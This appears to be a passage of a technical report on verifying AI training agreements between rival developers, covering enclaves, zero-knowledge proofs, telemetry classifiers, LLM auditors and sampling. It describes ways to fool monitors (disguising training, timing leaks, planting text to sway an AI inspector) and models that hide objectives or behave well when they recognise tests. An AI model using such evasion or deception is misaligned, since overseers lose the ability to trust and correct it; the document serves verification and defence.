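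Both systems released a short answer from secret evidence, as a watchdog would. But their machines were simple enough to examine part by part, and analysed measurements of a physical object. A watchdog would have to run a large language model on files that B's engineers wrote, perhaps to fool it. The two systems are therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on a sealed box with a one-word output, but they provide little evidence about whether the box could safely contain something as complicated as a language model.

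### Proofs instead of a sealed room

With a zero-knowledge proof, B does the computation on its own machines and sends A a proof that the result is correct. A never handles B's files, so there is no shared machine to seal.

These proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose B claims that

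[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50],

where a semicolon separates the rows. A picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying the second matrix by them gives 5 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 17 and 7 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 23. Multiplying the first matrix by 17 and 23 gives 63 and 143. B's claimed answer, multiplied by 1 and 2, also gives 63 and 143, so it passes. If B had written 23 instead of 22, the first number would have been 65.

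For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about a billion steps, while this check takes about three million. A false answer passes only if A happens to pick unlucky numbers, which is extremely unlikely if A picks from a large enough range. Real proof systems do something similar with matrices that A can't see. B first commits to the matrices, and the random check then uses only the commitments. Operations other than adding and multiplying need another method, such as proving that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

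*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) used these methods to prove that a hidden model produced a certain output from a known prompt. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof took under 15 minutes to produce and one to three seconds to check, and it was smaller than 200 kilobytes. The weights stayed secret, but the model's architecture had to be public because it determines the structure of the proof.

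In principle, B could run the watchdog on its own files and prove that the agreed model had answered yes. The watchdog's weights would be public and B's files hidden, the reverse of the usual arrangement. A would treat a missing proof as a no. But the 15-minute figure is for an input of about 2,000 tokens, and a training codebase may have millions.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) goes further by proving how a model was trained. In its system, ZKAudit, the developer commits to its training data and proves, step by step, that training on this data produced the final weights. The order of the data comes from a public source of random numbers, so the developer can't choose a convenient one. An auditor can then ask for the result of any exact calculation on the data and weights, such as whether the data contains a particular copyrighted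 text. The developer returns the answer with a proof.

A lacks this kind of evidence. A watchdog can't yet repeat training updates precisely enough to detect a secret grader. With a proof for every update, B would have to train on the scores it had committed to.

ZKAudit works only for much smaller models. Its audits cost as little as $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. Proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on how precisely the system stored its numbers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also say their proofs reveal the model's architecture and don't protect against poisoned training data. The proof confirms that B used the data it committed to, even if that data was designed to corrupt the model.

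### Where proofs stand in 2026

*zkLLMPoT* shows how researchers are getting around the cost of proving a training run. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one update of an image network. At that rate, a run of 10,000 updates would take more than 100 days to prove, and a large language model would take far longer. They therefore prove only how well the finished model performs:

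1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test material, so the developer can't tailor the model to it.
4. The developer runs the test and proves the score.

The prototype took 131 seconds to produce a proof of the operations it covers, for a model with 13 billion weights and a test of 512 tokens, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proof doesn't cover the developer's training data, so the method can't show that B kept a rule about training. The method would be more useful if A and B agreed on a rule about results, such as a minimum score on a test of how well monitors can read the model's reasoning.

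Most of these systems write proofs in whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions as they go. Converting a model's weights to whole numbers hardly changes its quality. For the 13-billion-weight model, a standard measure of prediction error rose only from 6.520 to 6.528. But the converted model can pick a different word from the one B's chips produced, so the proof may not match B's records exactly. Cankaya can reproduce the chips' rounding in ordinary software, but doing so inside a proof is an open problem.

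The public architecture is another obstacle, because B may consider its model's design as valuable as its weights. Cankaya mentions a method that hides the architecture and reveals only the model's approximate size, but so far it works for image networks. Some systems, such as *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a language model's calculations layer by layer, also depend on mathematics that a quantum computer could break. Quantum-resistant methods exist, but their proofs are larger.

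Unlike the other methods, a proof gives the same result to anyone who checks it. zkLLM and zkLLMPoT assume that the auditor honestly reports whether a proof passed. A might not, but B could show the same proof to anyone else. A and B could therefore use proofs now for small, exact parts of the plan, and the watchdog could spend its time on questions that need judgement.

### How much one word can reveal

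All three methods release a verdict, which carries some information. A weekly yes-or-no verdict can reveal at most 52 bits a year. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 8 trillion bits, so copying it through weekly verdicts would take about 150 billion years. B therefore doesn't need to worry that verdicts will reveal its weights.

Trade secrets are different because some are very short. If B's training recipe depended on 20 design choices with two options each, there would be about a million possible recipes, but A could identify B's in 20 weeks by asking one yes-or-no question a week, each about a different choice. A and B therefore need a fixed question as well as a short answer.

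Answers to a fixed question reveal far less than the maximum. If B passes 98% of its inspections, the verdict is usually the one A expected, so a weekly verdict carries about 0.14 bits on average, or roughly 7 bits a year. To send more, someone would have to corrupt the watchdog so that it encoded a secret in its verdicts, which would make some of them false. In Cankaya's room, B's own computer would produce a different verdict in those cases and block the false one.

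The watchdog could also leak information without changing its verdict:

- **Timing.** If a corrupted watchdog can release its verdict at any millisecond within an hour, it has 3.6 million moments to choose from. Its choice can carry almost 22 bits, more than the 20 answers in the example above. The relay in Cankaya's design prevents this by deciding when to send the verdict.
- **Faults.** A's computer can fail on purpose or give a wrong answer so that the comparison fails. Each week, A learns one bit from whether a verdict arrives.
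- **Refusals.** A refusal reveals nothing about B's files if it depends only on the question. But if the system refuses because it found fewer than three matching records, A learns that there were fewer than three.

A leakage budget limits the total information leaked through all these sources. With three possible answers, a year of weekly verdicts can carry at most about 82 bits. Failure to answer, if possible, is a fourth result and raises the maximum to 104 bits. If the companies allow no more than three failures a year before they investigate, the maximum falls to about 92 bits. Repeated inspections would also have to count toward the budget, because each one gives another answer.

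Cankaya would allow more leakage from a data centre's ordinary AI servers than from the inspection room. At 1,000 bits a second, stealing a one-terabyte model from those servers would take about 250 years. But the inspection room contains B's secrets alongside a computer that A controls, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even fewer than 10 bits could matter there. Encryption keys are especially at risk because many are only 256 bits long. The timing trick could reveal a key of that length over 12 verdicts, and A could then read any files the key protects if it already had encrypted copies. B should therefore remove passwords and keys from its files before the inspection.

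### Which method suits which rivals

A and B could start with an enclave in a guarded, neutral data centre, add proofs for exact checks, and move to isolated machines if they came to suspect the chipmaker or the guards. States might need isolated machines from the start. The costs in the table cover only the sealing. Cankaya wants an entire verification system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

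| Method | What the rivals have to trust | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 | Rivals it would suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The chipmaker, the attestation service and the people guarding the machine | Less than 5% slower on a graphics chip, plus the time to agree on the code | Evaluators have used it on a commercial model, but physical attacks can defeat it | Companies that buy from the same suppliers and can agree on a neutral site |
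| Redundant isolated machines | Their own computers, the optical parts and physical security | At least three groups of computers and a guarded room | A design based largely on existing parts; nobody has built the whole system | Hostile states, or companies that expect attacks by states |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Minutes of computing for one short text and a 13-billion-weight model; far more for training | Works for small models and short texts, but not for training large language models | Rivals that share no trusted hardware and have a rule they can state as an exact calculation |

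## Reading the evidence and reaching a verdict

Once B's files are inside the sealed setting, the watchdog has to use them to reach a verdict of yes, no or unsure. The easiest part is comparing fingerprints, which takes a few lines of ordinary code and gives the same result on any working computer. However, if B's software saves a settings file again with different line endings, the fingerprint changes even though every setting is the same. A and B's plan counts a mismatch as a breach, so B would have to keep exact copies of everything it fingerprinted.

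The rest of the inspection depends on estimates and judgement. In the earlier single-round calculation, a watchdog had to catch more than half of all breaches even if it never accused a compliant developer, and a larger share if it sometimes did. Researchers have begun to measure the accuracy of AI inspectors on tasks ranging from sorting power readings to finding a model's hidden aims.

### Telling training from inference

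If B trains a model in secret, its declared files won't include the job. The watchdog could look for it in telemetry, the data a chip produces about its own operation. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector for this from a language model. According to Cankaya, the inspector is a version of Claude in a scaffold, and it reads a recording of a chip's power use, memory, clock speeds, temperature and workload. It returns a verdict on whether the chip was training a model or only running one, along with a confidence level and the signals it relied on. Their demonstration also classified models by size.

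An ordinary statistical program can do the same sorting. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier is a set of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a 30-second stretch came from training. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else.

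Training a model is hard to hide because it takes more energy than running one. Running a model takes one pass through its calculations. Training adds a second pass to work out how to change each weight, which takes about twice as much computation as the first. Processing the same text therefore takes roughly three times as much energy in training.

Even with a false-flag rate of 3%, most of the classifier's flags can be wrong if secret training is rare. Suppose B's chips spend 1% of their time on it. Out of 10,000 stretches, the classifier would flag 99 of the 100 that contain training, but also about 300 of the other 9,900, so about three quarters of its flags would be wrong. The watchdog should therefore treat a flag as a reason to examine that job's records, not as a verdict.

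Rahman and Tajdari also played attacker and defender over five rounds. In each round they invented ways to disguise training, tried them on the existing classifier, and then retrained it. The last column of the table gives the retrained classifier's results on disguises that were not in its training data, which did include other disguises. Each range runs from the hardest disguise to the easiest.

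| How the attacker disguises training | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Varying how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training into inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| Combining methods on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
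| Exploiting a copy of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

An attacker with a copy of the classifier could train in four-second bursts across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that neither window contained much training. The attacker could also run the copy alongside the job and train only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. Such methods evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time.

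After retraining, only one disguise still went undetected more than half of the time. The classifier caught it 43% of the time, below the 50% that a single round requires. This disguise used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute and adjusts a small set of added weights. That is a problem for A and B, because B might need only a short fine-tuning run to break their rule. The classifier should stay sealed with the watchdog, and the companies should retrain it often.

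The results also depend on the readings being genuine, which would require hardware that B's software can't override. Telemetry can't show whether a training job broke the rule, because a run that rewards good-looking reasoning would draw about as much power as one that doesn't.

### One-word answers about private files

To find a forbidden reward, the watchdog has to read code. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a prototype in which a language model reads private files and may answer only True, False, Unsure or Error. Rowstron works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. If A used the system to inspect B, it would work as follows:

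1. B's software takes a fingerprint of every file, signs the list and gives it to the watchdog.
2. An AI agent on A's side splits A's broad question into narrow ones and sends the first.
3. The watchdog explores B's files with three tools, which list files, read them and search them. It checks each file against the signed list.
4. The watchdog gives one of the four answers, and a fixed filter blocks anything else.
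5. A's agent chooses its next question in light of the answer. When it has asked enough, it writes a conclusion.
6. Both sides sign a running fingerprint of everything that the watchdog requested and received. The full record, including the watchdog's reasoning, is encrypted so that only B can open it.

Rowstron suggests limits of about 40 questions per session and 50 tool uses per question. Each answer is one of four options and carries at most 2 bits, so a 40-question session can reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron argues that this is too few to reveal a 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions could reveal 320 bits, so B would also have to limit the number of sessions. A and B's own plan is stricter because its questions are fixed in advance.

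The experiments tested how well the system reads the evidence but did little to test the enclave's sealing. Rowstron simulated the enclave in software and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview over the internet, so Google's service received whatever the auditor sent it. An open model small enough to run inside the enclave would have kept the files private, but Rowstron judged the leading commercial models significantly better at the task.

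Rowstron first ran the system on its own code and a draft of the paper. Simple questions, such as whether a folder existed, took between 16 seconds and about two minutes. Six harder questions took just over an hour in total. At one point the draft described limits on the number of questions, but Rowstron had not yet programmed them, and the system reported that they were missing. A and B need an inspector that can detect when code does nearly everything its owner claims, but not all of it.

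The larger test covered 21 published computer science papers whose public code the system treated as private. Rowstron then repeated the test, giving A's side a wrong paper picked at random from the other 20.

| Question | Answers with the right paper | Answers with a wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
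| Does the code seem complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype |
| Is all the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable |

The system did well on the first two questions. It rejected every wrong paper, and its unexpected answers for the right papers seemed correct when Rowstron looked into them. But a random paper on another subject is easy to spot, and a cheating developer would instead supply code that matched its description in all but one place.

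The last three questions are about the code alone, so the choice of paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. The totals in the table understate this because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Answers to the cryptography question were the least stable, changing for 8 of the 21 codebases, even though it sounds like the most exact of the three. Rowstron thinks most of the changed answers were borderline.

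Rowstron also gave a second AI tool the code, the papers, the questions and the first system's verdicts. It disputed 11 of the 105 answers, none of them on the first two questions. In one codebase, the first system had reported insecure home-made cryptography where the second found only standard libraries. In another, the first system had called the code complete although the source files were empty shells. The second tool ran on the same Gemini model, so both could have made the same mistakes elsewhere, and Rowstron did not check every answer by hand.

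### Sorting work by its purpose

Sometimes the watchdog can see exactly what B did, but the verdict depends on why B did it. Anthropic's Clio system sorts customers' conversations with Claude by meaning and passes only broad summaries to Anthropic's staff. Cankaya notes that Clio has caught coordinated misuse, but that Anthropic deliberately keeps its output from triggering automatic penalties. A and B could similarly let a finding about purpose lead to UNSURE or a closer look, but not directly to NO.

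The rule forbids staff to discard versions of a model because the reasoning looks bad. Suppose B trains ten versions and discards the five whose reasoning a monitor rated worst. If B had chosen five at random, the probability of discarding exactly those would be 1 in 252. This is strong evidence that the choice was related to the reasoning. But the same five may also have scored worst on ordinary tests, which would be a legitimate reason to drop them. The watchdog would need those scores too, and if both explanations fitted the records equally well, it couldn't tell which was true.

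### Searching a model for a hidden aim

The hardest task is to work out what a finished model is trying to do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The researchers used invented documents to teach the model that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, give higher scores to answers with certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. The model's aim was to produce answers with those features, whether or not this helped the user.

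Three teams found the aim. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and they combined reading the data, provoking odd behaviour, and examining the model's internal calculations. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Four teams and one model are a small sample, but the result suggests that an inspector needs more access than the ability to send prompts.

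In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) then gave the search to AI agents. Many agents investigated the model separately, and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. That was impressive for an automated search at the time, but a watchdog with that detection rate wouldn't deter A or B in a single round.

*AuditBench* (2026) widens the test to 56 models with planted behaviours, some obvious and some subtle, all trained not to confess. The researchers gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and compared how often it succeeded. It did best with tools that only observe the suspect model's behaviour, especially those that had other models write varied prompts for it. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but less. Some tools worked well when tested alone but did little for the investigator.

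This seems to conflict with the 2025 game, where the only team that failed was the one without access to the weights or data. Part of the explanation may be that people and AI agents use the same tools differently. The successful teams could also read the training data, which may have helped them more than the weights did. A watchdog for A and B would have the training records in any case.

In *AuditBench*, how the researchers planted a behaviour also affected how hard it was to find. Behaviours that a model had learned from invented documents were easier to find than those it had learned from demonstrations, and better training against confession made the search harder. If B's engineers planted a behaviour, they would choose the method that made it hardest to find. But an unwanted aim can also arise by accident, and nobody knows whether accidental aims are easier or harder to detect than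 planted ones.

These experiments provide little information about false alarms, because an investigator can't wrongly accuse a clean model if every model has something planted in it. A watchdog that reported hidden aims would mostly inspect models that nobody had tampered with, and any large model does some strange things that a suspicious inspector could mistake for a secret purpose.

### Models that recognise a test

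Inspecting behaviour is also unreliable if the model behaves differently under inspection. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.83 (guessing would score 0.5), while people scored 0.92. A model that recognises tests could hide bad behaviour by behaving well during them, though recognising a test doesn't mean that it will do so.

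Researchers can look for such suspicions in the model's chain of thought, as long as it remains readable. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor. A and B's agreement is meant to prevent this, but it could happen without anyone breaking the rule. A YES from the watchdog would still be accurate, but it would no longer give A much reason to rely on the model's reasoning.

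The watchdog's main task avoids part of this problem, because B's logs describe a training run that is already over and don't change when they are read. But the watchdog is itself a language model, and if a disloyal watchdog can tell invented projects from real inspections, it could do its best work only on the invented ones. The companies should build the invented projects from real training code and real logs, changing as little as possible.

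### Making the developer prove its case

So far the watchdog has done all the searching. A and B could instead require the inspected developer to convince the watchdog that it complied. This might allow a weaker watchdog to judge a stronger system, because checking a good argument can be much easier than finding one.

A standard example from computer science uses two networks of points joined by lines. B claims that they are truly different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. For large networks, the watchdog may be unable to work this out for itself. It can still test B's claim:

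1. The watchdog secretly picks one of the networks at random and shuffles its labels.
2. It shows B the shuffled network and asks which of the two it came from.
3. If the networks are different and B has enough computing power, B always answers correctly.
4. If they are the same, the shuffled network could have come from either, so B can only guess and is right half of the time.

After 20 rounds, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected. The watchdog needed only a source of random numbers and the ability to keep its choice secret.

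Nobody has found such a procedure for the claim "we did not train against the chain of thought". *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) therefore studies how a weaker neural network could learn to question stronger ones that it can't trust. The two test tasks were solving a network puzzle of this kind and checking short programs for errors, both far simpler than judging a training codebase.

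At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used school mathematics problems and repeated the following cycle:

1. A large model writes solutions in one of two roles. The helpful prover has to write a correct and convincing solution, and the sneaky prover has to write a wrong but convincing one.
2. A much smaller model, the verifier, studies solutions marked right or wrong and learns to tell them apart.
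3. The large model practises both roles, with rewards for convincing the verifier.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions.

Over time, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People who had little time to check the work also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, presumably because it had learned to make mistakes that people overlook. The method also needs many examples with known answers. Mathematics problems come with answers, but the only such examples A and B would have are the projects they invented.

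For a rule about code, a breach is easier to prove than compliance. A critic can prove a breach by pointing to one path by which the reasoning reaches a score, which the watchdog can follow line by line, but B has to rule out every possible path to prove compliance. B can make this practical by running each grader as a separate program and using one short piece of code to pass it only the answer. The watchdog can then check that piece of code instead of the whole system.

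A's model could act as the critic inside the sealed setting. It could accuse B of anything, but an accusation would count only if the watchdog could follow the alleged path in the code. This would limit the harm from a biased critic and let a weaker watchdog benefit from A's more capable model without trusting it. If the critic found nothing, that would be weak evidence of compliance, because A's model might have missed a path.

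### Text written for the inspector

B supplies everything the watchdog reads, so B can include text meant to influence the verdict. The crudest method is a hidden instruction to approve the files. Rowstron concludes that the auditor can't avoid reading such text without also missing things it needs to see, and relies on deterrence instead. B has to plant the text before the audit, because the signed list already contains a fingerprint of each file. Once the auditor has read the text, it is part of a record that B has signed. B might also try to hide a planted file from searches. If the auditor then opens a file that an earlier search should have found, it can stop the audit with an error.

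Deterrence works only if someone eventually reads the full record. B holds the only key to it, and a clean answer from the auditor gives A no reason to demand access. Rowstron suggests asking the auditor whether the files contain signs of manipulation, but the text that fooled the model once could fool it again. A and B could have a neutral person open a few randomly chosen records each year, or have a newer model reread the files.

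Text can mislead an inspector without giving it instructions. B's documentation might state that the software removes the reasoning before grading, although a later change put it back. An inspector that trusted the documentation would clear B. If A found out, it would struggle to prove bad faith, because outdated documentation is common. B could also hide the breach in a codebase with thousands of files. An auditor limited to 50 tool uses per question can open only a small fraction of those files, so it has to guess from names and search results where to look.

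One defence is to separate reading from judging. A first model would read each file and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as which data a function receives and where it sends the result, with numbers replacing all the names B had chosen. A second model would judge from the forms alone, so no sentence written by B could reach it. B could still hide a forbidden data path by deceiving the first model about a single link in it, so ordinary code should check the forms wherever it can.

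None of the experiments with *Agentic Witnessing* included an opponent trying to mislead the auditor. The 21 codebases came from researchers who had published them and had no reason to deceive it. Cankaya lists resistance to such attacks among the open problems for AI inspectors, along with whether the advances that make the inspected systems more capable will also make inspectors harder to fool.

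### What the watchdog could judge for A and B today

The first four rows of the table are steps in A and B's plan. The others are questions that A might also want answered.

| What the watchdog has to judge | Method | How well it could do this in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the files match their fingerprints? | Ordinary code | Reliably |
| How often did a grader receive text copied from the reasoning? | Ordinary code | Reliably for exact copies, but it would miss summaries |
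| Could a score depend on the reasoning? | Language model | Probably well on honest code; unproven on code written to deceive |
| Has every earlier model on B's list passed? | Ordinary code | Reliably, if the list is complete |
| Did B's chips do undeclared training? | Telemetry classifier | Well for large jobs, poorly for disguised fine-tuning |
| Why did staff discard a version? | Statistics and a language model | Poorly |
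| What does the finished model aim at? | AI investigators | Too poorly for a verdict |

The plan can work only if the watchdog can tell whether a score could depend on the reasoning. Rowstron's auditor did best when it compared code with a specific description, and the second tool disputed only answers to questions that lacked one. A and B should therefore not ask whether B's training "looks compliant". Instead, the watchdog could list every function that affects a score, trace what each one receives, and name the line of code that supports each step. It could do this several times and answer UNSURE if the results differed.

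That would make the answers steadier, but a model can make the same mistake every time. It also wouldn't reveal a secret grader that B had left out of its files. Finding one would require the replay of training updates described earlier, which is not yet precise enough.

None of these experiments measured how often a model catches a forbidden reward that skilled engineers have hidden in real training code. A and B would need to know that rate before relying on the verdict, and they could estimate it from their invented projects.

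## How much to check and what it costs

Inspecting an entire training run could take more computing power than the run itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its attempts one token at a time. The watchdog can process a finished attempt in a single pass, which Rinberg and colleagues say is typically 3 to 10 times faster, but it has to repeat each update in full. If B spends 70 of every 100 chip-hours on attempts and 30 on updates, and the watchdog processes the attempts five times faster, a complete replay takes 14 + 30 = 44 chip-hours. If three groups of computers check one another, as in Cankaya's isolated room, they need 132 chip-hours in total.

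### Who supplies the computers

Whoever controls the watchdog's computers also controls how much it checks. B could claim a chip shortage in the month that it cheats. A could order far more checks than it needs, to raise B's costs or extract more information. A and B should therefore fix the number of checks in the agreement, share the cost, and treat a missed check as a failed one until someone explains it.

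Cankaya's design has three groups, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Together they might fill only three server racks, because they examine a small sample and don't have to answer customers quickly. Baker and colleagues write that someone still has to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

### Why a small sample can be enough

Let p be the share of B's records that break the rule. A record picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n such records are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

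1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records break the rule, 300 checks all come up clean with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they find at least one violation about 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of records that break the rule.

| Random checks | 1 record in 100 breaks the rule | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.01% |
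| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well in a huge data centre as in a small one. If there are very few records, the watchdog does slightly better, because it never draws the same one twice. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the exact formula for this case. If 10 of 200 training steps are bad, checking 10 steps has a 40.9% chance of finding at least one, compared with 40.1% under the simpler formula.

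B must not know in advance which records the watchdog will pick. Xia and colleagues propose that the auditor combine the fingerprint of the finished records with the next number from a public source of random numbers, and use the result to choose the sample.

If an accidental exposure affected 8% of training episodes, like the one at Anthropic, checking 36 episodes would give a 95% chance of finding it. At the 0.1% limit suggested for A and B's rule, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks. The search for copied reasoning takes little enough compute to run on every record, so the companies need sampling mainly for replay and for questions that a language model has to judge.

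### What sampling misses

Some violations matter even if they are rare. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If B used one request in a million for something forbidden, that would be 17,000 requests a day, and the watchdog would need about 3 million checks to have a 95% chance of finding one.

A serious breach of A and B's rule could also leave a single bad record. B could secretly train a second model against its chain of thought, then substitute that model's weights between two steps of the declared run. Xia and colleagues point out that later steps can be correct even if they start from a corrupted state. In a run of 10,000 steps, only the substitution would fail a replay, and 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it. The watchdog could instead compare successive checkpoints and look for an unusually large jump in the weights.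 B could avoid a jump by spreading the substitution over many steps, but then many more steps would fail a replay.

The formula also holds only if the watchdog recognises every violation it checks. If it recognises each one with probability s, a random check finds a violation with probability ps, and the chance of finding at least one in n checks becomes 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ. With p = 1% and s = 50%, the watchdog needs about 600 checks instead of 300.

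B can choose a breach that makes ps small. If it hides a secret score in the rounding of every update, as described earlier, p is 100% but s may be close to zero. If the watchdog never recognises a certain disguise, s is zero and more checks don't help.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If one check in 1,000 wrongly flags a clean record, 300 checks give an honest developer a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance below 10%, the error rate must be below about one in 2,800 for 300 checks, and about one in 28 million for 3 million checks. The watchdog can repeat a failed check on another machine before reporting it, which removes false alarms from random faults but not from mistakes the watchdog makes every time.

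### Looking where cheating is likely

The watchdog could save work by concentrating on suspicious records. Xia and colleagues tried this on fine-tuning runs that adjusted a small set of added weights. They ranked the steps by how sharply the model's error changed and how far the weights moved, then drew part of the sample from the most unusual steps and the rest at random.

This cut audit time by 49% and 67% compared with purely random sampling for two kinds of cheating with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Both methods aimed for at least a 90% chance of picking a bad step. But when the developer skipped updates and none of the bad steps looked unusual, the audit took 38% longer. These comparisons also overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers decided how many steps to check using knowledge of the cheating that an auditor wouldn't have. B could also try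 to make its bad steps look ordinary, so part of the sample should always be random.

One check may require replaying several steps, because the watchdog has to start from the last saved checkpoint. If B saves a checkpoint every 10 steps, an average check replays 5.5 steps. Saving more often reduces the replay but takes more storage.

In separate tests, Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. This is encouraging because the update is the part of training that is hardest for the watchdog to check. But B's main reinforcement learning run would be much larger and would spread the work over many more chips.

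### The price of a check

zkLLM, the proof system described earlier, reportedly takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights on one graphics chip. At that speed, 300 proofs take 67 hours and 3,000 take 28 days. Other measurements differ. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model, while *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports about 25 minutes for 32 layers, using a modified version of the software and a different card.

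Karvonen and colleagues cite a much more pessimistic estimate of 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens of output. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token as the model writes it. A watchdog that checks a finished text needs to prove only one pass over the whole text.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 32-billion-weight model's computation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents. This is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM for the same number of weights and tokens. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. They also cover a version of the model converted to whole numbers, which B would have to use for its real work. The converted model's top-ranked next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions.

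Solberg also describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic. It proves 1,024-token passages at about 111 tokens per second for a model with 400.7 billion weights, about 16 billion of which are active for each token. By default, each proof confirms only the next token after the passage. That could be enough to check a grader that outputs only a one-token score.

The table compares these systems with replay and with reading by a language model. It applies Solberg's price of about $2.50 per chip-hour throughout, although the chips differ. The replay row uses Solberg's finding that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves. The last row assumes that an open model of the same size reads each record and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each taking 3 to 10 times as long as a token it reads.

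| Type of check | Weights in the model | Tokens per record | Time for 300 checks on one chip | Cost of 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM proof | 13 billion | 2,048 | 67 hours | $170 |
| Sable proof | 32 billion | 4,096 | 7.7 hours | $19 |
| FlashProve proof | 400.7 billion | 1,024 | 46 minutes | $2 |
| Replay | 32 billion | 4,096 | 10 minutes | Under 50 cents |
| Reading and judging | 32 billion | 4,096 | 18 to 35 minutes | About $1 |

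These are rough estimates of the computing cost alone. Replay and reading also need a sealed setting, and running them on three groups of computers would triple their cost. A leading commercial model would cost more than the open model in the last row. Rowstron's auditor used a leading commercial model and took about ten minutes for each harder question, so answering 300 of them one at a time would take about 50 hours.

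Even 3 million checks would cost only about $4,000 by replay, or $190,000 with Sable. So for short records, false alarms are the main obstacle to finding very rare violations. Cankaya calculates that even with zkLLM, 100 of the fleet's 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, A could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rule. Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 chips for a model 100 times larger.

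Proving training updates is harder. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on how many added weights the step adjusts. At that speed, proving 300 steps would take 84 minutes to 2.6 hours. But each of those steps used only 2,048 tokens, far fewer than a step in a large run.

The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds, but it replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with an assumption about how neural networks behave. Its proofs also contain some of the model's weights, which B would not want to show A.

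### A rival that must not be caught

A and B only need to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, rather than impossible. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced a cryptographic model of this situation. A covert adversary is willing to cheat, but not if it is too likely to be caught. Earlier work had mostly assumed that parties either follow the protocol while trying to learn what they can from it, or will do anything to break it. A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if it detects an attempt to cheat with probability at least ε.

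Their example uses the garbled circuits described earlier. One party prepares several copies of the encrypted circuit. The other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check them, then uses the unopened copy for the real computation. With ten copies, a single bad one goes undetected only if it is the unopened one, which happens one time in ten. Together with a similar precaution for the inputs, this gives a deterrence factor of about 90%.

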